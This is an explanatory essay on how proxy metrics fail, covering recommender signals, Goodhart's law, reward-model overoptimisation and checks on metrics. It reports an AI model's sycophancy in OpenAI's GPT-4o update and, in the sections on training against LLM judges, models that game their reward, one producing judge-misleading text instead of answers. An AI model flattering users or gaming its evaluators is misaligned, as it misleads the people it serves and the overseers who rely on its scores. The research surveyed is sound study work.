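Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed, so the ranking was a success by that measure. But judged by what participants said, it was only slightly better than showing the latest tweets, and it was worse for political tweets.

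Engagement was still some guide to what people wanted, since participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. It failed most clearly for the kind of content where a tweet can hold people's attention by making them angry.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row may also have tired them, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

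### One act with several possible reasons

An accurate log of what people did can still mislead a developer about why they did it. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. Developers can't reliably tell these reasons apart from watch time alone. He imagines a person who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed may keep showing them material about the illness.

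In January 2026, Meta described how poorly viewers' behaviour on Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos, had reflected their interests. Each day, Meta picks viewing sessions at random and shows a one-question survey in the feed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who chose to respond, then sorts them into match and no match.

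Meta used the answers to check its earlier rules for identifying people's interests. The rules had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the matches they identified were wrong. Their recall was 45.4%, so they missed more than half of the real matches.

Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers. It relies mainly on the existing ranking system's predictions of what the viewer will do, but also uses information about the viewer's habits and the video. In effect, the model learns which patterns of behaviour go with real interest.

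| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Matches found, per 1,000 videos | 178 | 260 |
| False matches, per 1,000 videos | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed, per 1,000 videos | 215 | 133 |

The last three rows are calculated from Meta's percentages, which together imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. Choosing videos at random would therefore have had a precision of 39%, not far below that of the earlier rules. Labelling every video a mismatch would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules were. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it identifies as matches are still mismatches.

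Meta gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and demotes those with low predicted interest. It also uses the predictions earlier, when the system picks which videos to consider. In live experiments with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more users kept returning. Better ratings are to be expected from a system trained to predict them. The gains in engagement and retention are more informative, because they suggest that the old rules were failing even by Meta's usual measures.

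#### Interest is also a proxy

A video can match someone's interests without doing them any good. A man trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches his interests a great deal.

Matching someone's interests may not even be a good sign that they will come back. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, tested three survey questions on a large social media platform. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 responses from 18 countries. The researchers first used past behaviour and other data to predict whether people would return the next day, and were right 78.0% of the time. They then added the answers to one question at a time.

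| Information used | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
|---|---|
| No survey answers | 78.0% |
| Whether the video matched the viewer's interests | 78.2% |
| Whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 78.0% |
| How likely the viewer was to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's live results. One answer about one video may be a poor predictor of whether a person will return tomorrow, but a ranking system that uses predicted answers changes everything that person sees.

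The question about returning works better partly because it asks people to predict what the company wants to know. Bakhshi and colleagues used it in a 14-day live experiment, and visits per user rose by about 0.03%. The question is useful to a company that wants return visits, but a person could return every day to an app they wish they used less.

### Clicks and subscriber retention at Netflix

Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so its live experiments track cancellations as well as viewing.

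The simplest way to score a Netflix recommendation is to give it 1 point if the member plays the title and 0 if not. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call this a strong baseline but warn that optimising for it too heavily can promote clickbait. Suppose 100 people see a misleading picture for a film, and ten start the film but only two finish. A more honest picture persuades six to start, and five of them finish. The misleading picture scores higher, even though it disappoints eight of the ten people who start the film.

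Retention avoids this problem but is hard to use for training. A member sees hundreds of recommendations before deciding whether to renew, so Netflix can't tell from that decision which of them helped. Netflix therefore scores each recommendation by a combination of signals, such as whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. Because a member may take weeks to finish a series, Netflix predicts the missing signals from what the member has done so far.

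This combined score is still a proxy. Pan and colleagues say that models that do better offline often show flat or negative results in live experiments. They think this is usually because the score doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction.

Netflix has since gone further with a ranker built on a language model. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) describe how separate models estimate which kinds of viewing go with good long-term results, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Training then gives more weight to those kinds of viewing. They warn that without this step the ranker might favour binge-watching over discovery. The weights also reflect Netflix's business aims, such as balancing films against games, so a high score isn't purely a measure of what members value.

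Li and colleagues tested the ranker for four weeks on about 10% of Netflix's traffic. It improved on the existing system by about 1.6% offline and by 0.006% on Netflix's main live measure. The live gain was statistically significant, but four weeks is a short time to judge long-term satisfaction.

Other services have also found that immediate and lasting results can conflict. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a live experiment with a podcast recommender designed around long-term listening. Listening time over 60 days per recommendation shown rose by more than 10%, but listeners discovered slightly fewer new shows. A team that counted only discoveries would have rejected the new version.

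Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what people want than others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and engaging deeply with varied content were among the strongest predictors of retention, while heavy shallow browsing was often misleading. The evidence is observational, so people who save items may have been more likely to return anyway.

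Retention is also an incomplete measure of what people want. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user keeps visiting as long as the net value is above zero, so a company that tracked only retention couldn't distinguish an app worth 6 per visit from one worth 1. High retention doesn't prove that the content is good for users, either. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), low-quality content such as clickbait typically hurts retention, but sensitive content is often good for both engagement and retention.

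### When recommendations change people's tastes

Equating more engagement with more value also assumes that people's tastes stay fixed while the company measures them. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight (2026) summarises a model from his article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in which listeners enjoy a style more as they become familiar with it, but eventually tire of it.

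Suppose a listener would rate an unfamiliar style 3 out of 10 on first hearing, 8 after twenty songs and 4 after two hundred. A service that tries two songs will classify the style as disliked. If the listener reaches twenty songs some other way, the service will classify it as a favourite and play it until the listener tires of it. The service could make both mistakes even if it correctly predicted the listener's response to the next song every time.

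Knight identifies two separate causes:

- **Short tests.** A service may understand that tastes change but run experiments for weeks or months, when tastes take years to develop. His example is hip-hop, which many listeners needed time to appreciate. He argues that an algorithm testing it on disco fans in 1978 would have seen low engagement and stopped promoting it.
- **Mistaking familiarity for quality.** A service may treat engagement as a fixed fact about the music, without realising that its own past recommendations helped to produce it. Its predictions then keep coming true because it keeps recommending the same things.

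In the model, a moderate amount of random error makes listeners better off in the long run, because mistakes introduce them to unfamiliar styles and give them a rest from their favourites. Too much error makes them worse off. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Knight checked his proofs with a thousand simulated runs, and that the model used no data from real listeners.

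The hip-hop example is therefore a thought experiment, and no one knows how common this kind of boredom is on real services. Errors help only because the simulated service explores too little, and Knight says that services could explore more on purpose, so the finding isn't a reason to build a less accurate recommender.

A survey wouldn't solve this problem, because a listener who hears an unfamiliar style for the first time may honestly say they don't want more of it.

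### ChatGPT users who liked being flattered

People can also sincerely approve of something that doesn't help them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

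OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI didn't work out how much of the problem came from the ratings.

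Offline evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

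A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, so it is closer to a survey answer than to an impulsive click. But users give it before they know how the advice will turn out. Someone who asks whether to leave a secure job and start a business may be delighted with an encouraging reply. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the goal is for ChatGPT to help people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. A rating given seconds after the reply can't show whether the advice led to a good decision.

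The live experiment was unlikely to reveal the mistake because it relied on similar evidence. OpenAI's live experiments use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that users like because it flatters them could do well on all of these.

OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when live experiments look good.

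### The case for trusting behaviour over surveys

Surveys also have serious weaknesses. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) is too generous in describing questionnaire answers as sparse but high in quality because they directly reflect users' true satisfaction.

One problem with surveys is that few people answer them. Suppose 40% of viewers like a video, and 3% of those who like it answer the survey, compared with 1% of the rest. Then about 67% of the answers will be favourable. Bakhshi and colleagues reweight survey answers so that respondents match other users in characteristics such as age, region and activity. But this can't fully correct the bias if people who like a video are more likely to answer than otherwise similar people who don't.

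Most people never answer a survey about most videos, so companies have to predict the missing answers. A feed meant to reflect survey answers therefore relies mostly on predictions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms found the same prediction model performed differently on different types of content.

People may also answer as the person they would like to be. Someone might ask for more documentaries but enjoy comedies every evening. A service that followed their answers would recommend documentaries they never start. Others won't admit to an interest in celebrity gossip, or won't tell a company that they want information about an embarrassing illness. In these cases, what people choose in private may be better evidence of what they want than what they say.

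The wording of a question matters too. A viewer can truthfully say that each of forty videos was worth the time and still regret the hour spent watching them.

Following people's stated preferences can also have side effects. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents. They contained less hostility towards the participant's own side than Twitter's selection did, but about as much towards the other side.

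Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the reader's opponents greatly reduced such hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands might get different results.

### Choosing between the signals

The better guide depends mainly on how much thought the act involved and whether the person is in a position to judge.

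| Situation | Better guide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The act is itself the target, such as a click on an advertisement | Behaviour | The developer doesn't need to infer anything further |
| The act takes effort, and the person repeats it after time to reflect | Behaviour | Impulse is a less likely explanation |
| An honest answer would be embarrassing or unflattering | Behaviour | People may hide or misjudge what they want |
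| The act is quick or automatic, or could have several reasons | Survey | The log doesn't contain the reason |
| The person wants to change a habit | Survey or direct instruction | Past behaviour is what they want to change |
| The person can't judge yet, as with advice or unfamiliar music | Neither alone | Only later results or an expert's judgement can settle the question |

Developers also must decide what to do when the signals conflict. In October 2026, Facebook began letting people describe in their own words what they want to see, but it combines those instructions with its existing signals. Trattner argues that if someone pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last a month, even if they read one related article in the meantime. If someone only asks to see less of a topic, the system can reasonably adapt to their later behaviour.

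Companies rarely need to rely on one signal. Meta's method for Reels surveys a random sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to what people want, then uses behaviour to rank videos for everyone. Teams using this method should check results separately for each type of content, because a good average can hide a failure like the one with Twitter's political tweets.

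## Why a metric that tracks the goal can fail once it is optimised

A company may find that its metric closely matches what users want, but it has only checked this on the systems it already has. The match may disappear once developers, or an automatic training program, start working to raise the metric.

People call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) recount in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

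The saying covers both a score that exaggerates real progress and a score that rises while the system gets worse. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose a program writes 100 candidate summaries of an article and shows the reader the one with the highest score. Among the candidates, score and usefulness are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve), with a correlation of 0.6. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with a perfect metric would give a summary about 2.5 standard deviations more useful than the average candidate. Choosing with this metric gives an average gain of about 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations.

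The rest of the winner's high score is luck. If the score is usefulness plus independent random error, a correlation of 0.6 means that usefulness accounts for 36% (0.6²) of the variance in scores. Usefulness also accounts, on average, for 36% of the winner's lead, by a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If one point is one standard deviation of usefulness, the winner scores about 4.2 points above average, and only 1.5 of those points come from usefulness.

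The reader still gets a better summary, and a longer search would improve it further. Choosing from 10,000 candidates would improve usefulness by 2.3 standard deviations. Normally distributed error makes the improvement look larger than it is, but doesn't reverse it.

Scores are a weak guide to which of the top candidates are most useful. Among the top-scoring 1%, the correlation between score and usefulness is only about 0.23, because their scores differ little while their usefulness still varies a lot.

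### Rare but enormous errors

Errors aren't always normally distributed. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program and gets an enormous score regardless of how useful it is. The table shows the average improvement in usefulness, in standard deviations, with and without the fault.

| Candidates | Normal error only | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
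| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The fault hardly matters when the program picks from 10 candidate summaries, but when it picks from 10,000, it almost always chooses a faulty one, which is no more useful than a summary chosen at random. A developer who had checked the metric on 100 summaries would have had a 90% chance of never seeing the fault.

Statisticians call an error distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the error has a heavy enough tail compared with the target, the metric and the target become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring candidates, so raising the metric further does harm. They estimate that for such errors, keeping less than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive even when the overall correlation between metric and target is 0.9. Safely keeping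 only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) shows that it also matters which candidates receive the large errors. If the fault mostly affected very poor summaries, searching through 10,000 candidates would produce a very poor summary rather than an average one.

### Putting effort into the score

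In these examples, the program wrote its candidates without using the score, then used the score to choose among them. Developers who know the metric can instead change the system in whatever way raises the score with the least effort.

Let *x* be the effort a team puts into useful content and *y* the effort it puts into matching the wording of the reference summaries. The target is *x*, but the metric is *x* + 2*y*. Three teams have 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and each splits its effort equally between the two. A fourth team also has 3 units but cares only about the metric.

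| Team | *x* | *y* | Metric | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1, equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Budget 2, equal split | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Budget 3, equal split | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Budget 3, highest metric | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The first three teams split their effort equally between wording and content, and among them the metric and the target are perfectly correlated. But a unit of effort earns two points on the metric when spent on wording and only one when spent on content, so the fourth team puts all its effort into wording. The metric rises from 4.5 to 6, and the target falls from 1.5 to 0. Collecting more data from teams that split their effort equally would never reveal this risk.

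If the metric were 2*x* + *y*, the first three teams would have the same scores as before. But the fourth team would put all its effort into content, and the target would rise from 1.5 to 3. A developer can't use past correlation to tell the harmful metric from the helpful one, and has to know which kinds of work raise each score with the least effort.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the underlying argument about employees in 1991. If an employer pays only for the parts of a job that are easy to measure, employees will put less effort into the rest. A teacher paid by test results, for example, may stop teaching anything that isn't on the test.

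Product teams can do the same thing without meaning to. Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, explains in *When Proxy Metrics Break* that the company wants to keep listeners for the long term but needs faster measures, such as how many songs people like. Someone who likes a song probably intends to come back to it. But if a team makes the like button bigger, likes will go up even though the music is no better. Schultzberg has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% and later find that the long-term metric had barely moved.

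### Training summarisers to score well

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a summariser in three ways on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The standard method taught it to predict each reference summary word by word. The second, reinforcement learning, had it write its own summaries and raised the probability of those with high ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with the reference. The third combined the two. Five people then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written them.

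| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Raising ROUGE-L | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest score and the worst summaries, which often ended in fragments. Fragments can match words in the reference summary without forming sentences. One summary of a Formula 1 story ended in stray words and full stops, yet its ROUGE-1 score was 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the standard version's summary.

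The combined method raised ROUGE-L by less but improved both ratings. Raising ROUGE was therefore not harmful when the training also rewarded well-formed text.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people to choose between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a reward model to predict their choices. They used reinforcement learning to optimise summarisers for the reward model's score, to varying degrees, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less as optimisation continued, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

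One of the most heavily optimised summaries, of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of unrelated posts contained some of the same odd phrases, though they still gave a rough idea of what each post was about.

More moderate optimisation worked well. People preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

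Stiennon and colleagues also had a program choose the best of up to 2,048 candidate summaries. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when the program chose by ROUGE than when it chose by the reward model. ROUGE also became less informative as the summarisers improved. It matched people's choices about 57% of the time for summaries from the older kind of model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on preferences. Nobody had trained that model to raise ROUGE, so a metric can stop being useful even if developers optimise something else.

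Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall more precisely. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Optimising a small model's score first raised the large model's score, then lowered it. When a program chose the best of many candidates, the large model's score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

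Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen outputs have moved from what the original system would produce. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

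Normally distributed error can't explain the fall by itself, because the large model's score would then have kept rising. Gao and colleagues point out that either the error had a different distribution or something else was also going wrong.

### Building the judge into the system

A developer can also raise a score by copying the evaluator, as with the TREC entry that exploited the LLM judge UMBRELA. Clarke and Dietz (2024) explain in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that their entry used a similar judge rather than UMBRELA itself. They collected the top 20 results from each of 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o grade them, then compare the best ones in pairs to decide the final order. The entry came 5th of 75 according to UMBRELA but 28th according to human assessors.

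An LLM judge can still be useful in a search system. Another of their entries used one to re-rank the results of the organisers' baseline system, which moved it from 9th to 4th place according to the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would have happened if every entry had re-ranked its results with UMBRELA. Re-ranking consistently improved the search results according to the human assessments, but it made UMBRELA much worse at ranking the systems. Among the top 60, Kendall's tau between its ranking and the human one fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning the rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's assessments, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human ones.

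In this case, optimisation ruined the metric without making the systems worse. A team could benefit from using UMBRELA in its search engine, but it would need another way to measure the benefit.

The human assessments covered only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Thomas and colleagues also object that a disagreement between a model and human assessors doesn't show which is wrong, because assessors make mistakes too. But UMBRELA's judgments can hardly be an independent check on rankings that UMBRELA produced.

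### Training against LLM judges

Developers now use LLM judges to provide the reward in training, especially for tasks where a program can't check the answer. Maths problems are useful for studying this practice because researchers can compare the judge's verdict with the correct answer.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, rewarding solutions that an LLM judge rated correct. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the right answer. The table shows results for the smaller model on 200 new problems, before and after 150 training steps. The second column shows how often each judge initially scored a correct solution above a wrong one.

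| Judge | Initial accuracy in pairs | Solutions accepted | Solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

All three judges could at first tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well, but after training all three accepted more solutions even though no more of them were correct. The most accurate judge was the hardest to fool, but it still accepted one solution that was correct until the last step, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

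Wang also trained both models with a reward for correct answers. The larger model's accuracy rose from 61% to 65%. With the best judge as the reward, its accuracy ended at 61%, while the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%. The smaller model didn't clearly improve even with the correct-answer reward, so the judges weren't necessarily the reason it failed to improve.

A judge's accuracy on stored data doesn't reliably predict what will happen when a model is trained against that judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) used the large model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for the target and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. One judge learned only from those scores, while another also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The two agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on stored data,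 with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.860 and 0.859. Models trained against the first judge earned nearly perfect scores from it but poor scores from gpt-oss-120b, whereas models trained against the second earned high scores from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b.

A model trained against the second judge also only appeared to succeed. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it had stopped answering requests and was producing text that misled judges into giving high marks. The same approach worked on a different judge in a public benchmark, where this small model beat a much stronger one in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

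A less accurate judge is sometimes better for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. With the more capable of the two judges, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet training on them gave better results in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings can separate responses that would all receive the same verdict, which gives the model more to learn from. However, the differences were mostly small, and another LLM judge produced the final scores.

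Optimisation can also exploit a judge without retraining the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that drifted towards keywords that its judge scored highly, because copying the vocabulary was an easier way to raise the score than being precise. The example with *x* and *y* shows the same diversion of effort.

### When optimising a metric is safe

Optimising a metric is safe when the easiest ways to raise it also improve the target. It does harm when the developer or training program can find an easier way to raise the metric than improving the target, and that way diverts effort from the real work or damages the output. Wang's reward for correct answers was safe because a model couldn't raise it without getting more answers right.

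Schultzberg similarly says that raising a proxy metric for a product should improve the long-term result if the change affects that result only through the proxy. He warns that this condition is extremely difficult to verify, and that the relationship between the proxy and the result may hold only over a certain range. For example, liking songs might help keep listeners at first but make no difference once they have liked hundreds. A change can even raise a proxy that is good for the long-term result and still harm that result in some other way, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

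A metric can be good enough for choosing a variant and still be a bad reward for training. A team that chooses among ten variants, none of them built to raise the metric, can only select a shortcut that one of the ten already takes. A training program can try millions of outputs and keep adjusting the model towards whatever scores well, so it can find shortcuts that none of those variants take.

The usual development loop is somewhere in between. In each round the team only chooses between variants, but it learns which kinds of change raise the score and makes more of them. The agreement between metric and goal that the team measured before the first round may no longer hold after the fiftieth.

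### Remedies

#### Stopping early

In the example with the faulty scoring program, choosing from 100 candidates gave a better result than choosing from 10 or 1,000. It is hard to know when to stop, because the metric keeps rising after the target has started to fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of data used to train the reward model. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

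√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the data and *K* is the KL divergence from the original system. Once *K* is larger than about log *M*, more optimisation can't help and may do harm. For a program that picks the best of *n* candidates, *K* is about log *n* − 1, so *n* can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The benefit grows much more slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable improvement by only about 40%.

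Aouad and colleagues' experiments fitted the formula closely over that range. However, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and found the best stopping point from its scores. A real team doesn't have those scores, so the experiments tested how high the peak was, but not whether the rule would help a team find it. The rule also assumes that the people making the comparisons judged the right thing.

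Another common approach is to penalise a model during training for moving too far from the original. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent models from exploiting their judges.

Stopping early does not help if optimising the metric makes the system worse at its goal from the start. In the example with *x* and *y*, every unit of effort that a team moves from content to wording lowers the target. In Wang's experiment with the OLMo 2 judge, the smaller model's average accuracy was below its starting level at every check during training.

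#### Several unlike metrics

Combining metrics can reduce the incentive to exploit their loopholes. Suppose three metrics all reward useful content but have different loopholes, giving scores of *x* + 2*a*, *x* + 2*b* and *x* + 2*c*, where *x* is effort spent on content and *a*, *b* and *c* are effort spent on each loophole. In the average of the three scores, a unit of effort adds one point if spent on content but only two-thirds of a point if spent on a loophole, so a developer maximising the average does best by working on content. If all three metrics had the same loophole, averaging them would change nothing.

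Paulus and colleagues' combined method worked in this way, because the word-prediction part of the training discouraged the fragments that ROUGE-L did not penalise. A follow-up, *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), rewarded a learned combination of metrics that gave less weight to ROUGE-L, and people rated the resulting summaries as significantly more relevant.

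Adding more reward signals doesn't always give more protection against exploitation. OpenAI's GPT-4o update became flattering because OpenAI added a reward signal that, along with other changes, weakened the one that had limited flattery. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023, cited in Aouad and colleagues) found that combining several reward models reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

Correcting for one known loophole may not stop over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. These methods can favour long answers, but correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

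#### A second measure kept out of training

A team can keep a second measure out of training and stop when it falls. This works only if the second measure doesn't have the same weakness as the first. Suppose the team in the earlier example moves all its effort from an equal split into wording. A second measure of *x* + 0.5*y* would fall from 2.25 to 1.5, and the team would stop. With a measure of *x* + 1.5*y*, the score would rise from 3.75 to 4.5, and the change would look like an improvement.

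Liu and colleagues' experiment had the second kind of result. They kept gpt-oss-120b out of the models' training, but the same text misled both gpt-oss-120b and the judge that had learned from it. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't help. The researchers found the problem by reading the outputs.

A second measure also loses its independence if the team uses it too often, because discarding versions until one passes optimises that measure as well. The same can happen when developers adjust an LLM judge to match human ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the adjustments fitted the judge to the ten tuning cases rather than to human judgement in general.

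The best second measure is therefore one close to the target that the team uses sparingly. Schultzberg says Spotify often releases a successful change to 90% of users and leaves the other 10% on the old version for several weeks. A few weeks is too short to measure long-term retention, but the company can see whether more people are still listening after six weeks.

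## Checking a metric before anyone uses the system

A team with stored outputs and a few people who know the job can catch many bad metrics before any user sees the system. Thomas and colleagues organise the checks under six principles. A metric can pass any one of these checks and still be wrong for the user.

| Check | What the team does | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
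| Define the target | Writes down what counts as a good output, and for whom | Different people can apply the definition and agree | The metric may not measure the target |
| Test against theory | Works out how the score should respond to changes in quality | The metric's design fits the team's idea of quality | That idea may be mistaken |
| Test reliability | Repeats the evaluation on the same data and on new samples | The result doesn't depend on chance | The score may repeat the same mistake every time |
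| Compare with related measures | Correlates the score with other measures of the same thing | The measures have something in common | Users may not care about what they have in common |
| Compare with gold assessments | Checks the score against people with the real need, or against outputs with known faults | The score matches those people or detects those faults | Other users and faults may give different results |
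| Read individual cases | Has experts read both agreements and disagreements | The experts found no pattern in the errors | They may have overlooked one |

Suppose a hospital is building a system that summarises patient notes for a doctor taking over the night shift. It plans to have an LLM judge read the notes and each summary, then score the summary from 0 to 100 for "completeness and accuracy". This example and its numbers are invented.

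### Defining the target

Thomas and colleagues consider defining the target the hardest and most important step. The definition should be precise enough for an independent researcher to apply it consistently, but common targets such as "relevance" and "satisfaction" are rarely defined that precisely.

Even a term that sounds precise can have two meanings. Dai and colleagues point out that under the SummEval guidelines for "consistency", raters judged whether the summary matched the article and whether it reproduced all the facts. Another research group checked only the facts that the summary stated. A summary that correctly reports only one of a patient's two drugs could lose marks under the SummEval definition and get full marks under the other.

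Thomas and colleagues find it easier to begin with examples of bad outputs, and also recommend deciding in advance how to treat ambiguous ones. Using Sparck Jones's purpose factors, the hospital might write:

- **Purpose:** The reader is a doctor who knows medicine but not the patient. The doctor has about a minute per patient at the start of the shift, and uses the summary to decide whom to see first and what to do before morning.
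- **Target:** After a minute with the summary, the doctor lists the same urgent actions, with the same drugs and doses, as a doctor who has had time to read all the notes.
- **A bad summary:** It leaves out that the day team stopped a blood thinner before surgery.
- **An ambiguous case:** A blood result is slightly abnormal. It counts as urgent only if the ward's guidelines call for a repeat test before morning.

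A target can become outdated if people start using the system for something else. Thomas and colleagues know of few published accounts of a team setting new targets. One is *Understanding and Evaluating User Satisfaction with Music Discovery* (Garcia-Gathright, St. Thomas and colleagues, 2018). A team at Spotify had realised that people were using a recommender in ways its designers had not anticipated. Qualitative and quantitative researchers defined new targets together, then identified ways to measure them on the live service.

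Before launch, a team can still watch people do the job without the system. The hospital could watch doctors hand over patients and note what the incoming doctor asks about.

### Testing against theory

The team then writes down how a good score should respond to changes in quality, and checks whether the metric responds that way. For search results, Thomas and colleagues cite Alistair Moffat's proposed rule that adding more results to the end of a ranking should not lower its score. This is reasonable for search because people can stop reading at any point. But a doctor has to read a handover summary to the end in case the last line is urgent, so extra text takes up time even when it comes last.

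If a metric combines several components, the team should also check that each one moves the total in the expected direction. For example, if summaries with fewer factual errors tend to get lower totals, another component is outweighing accuracy.

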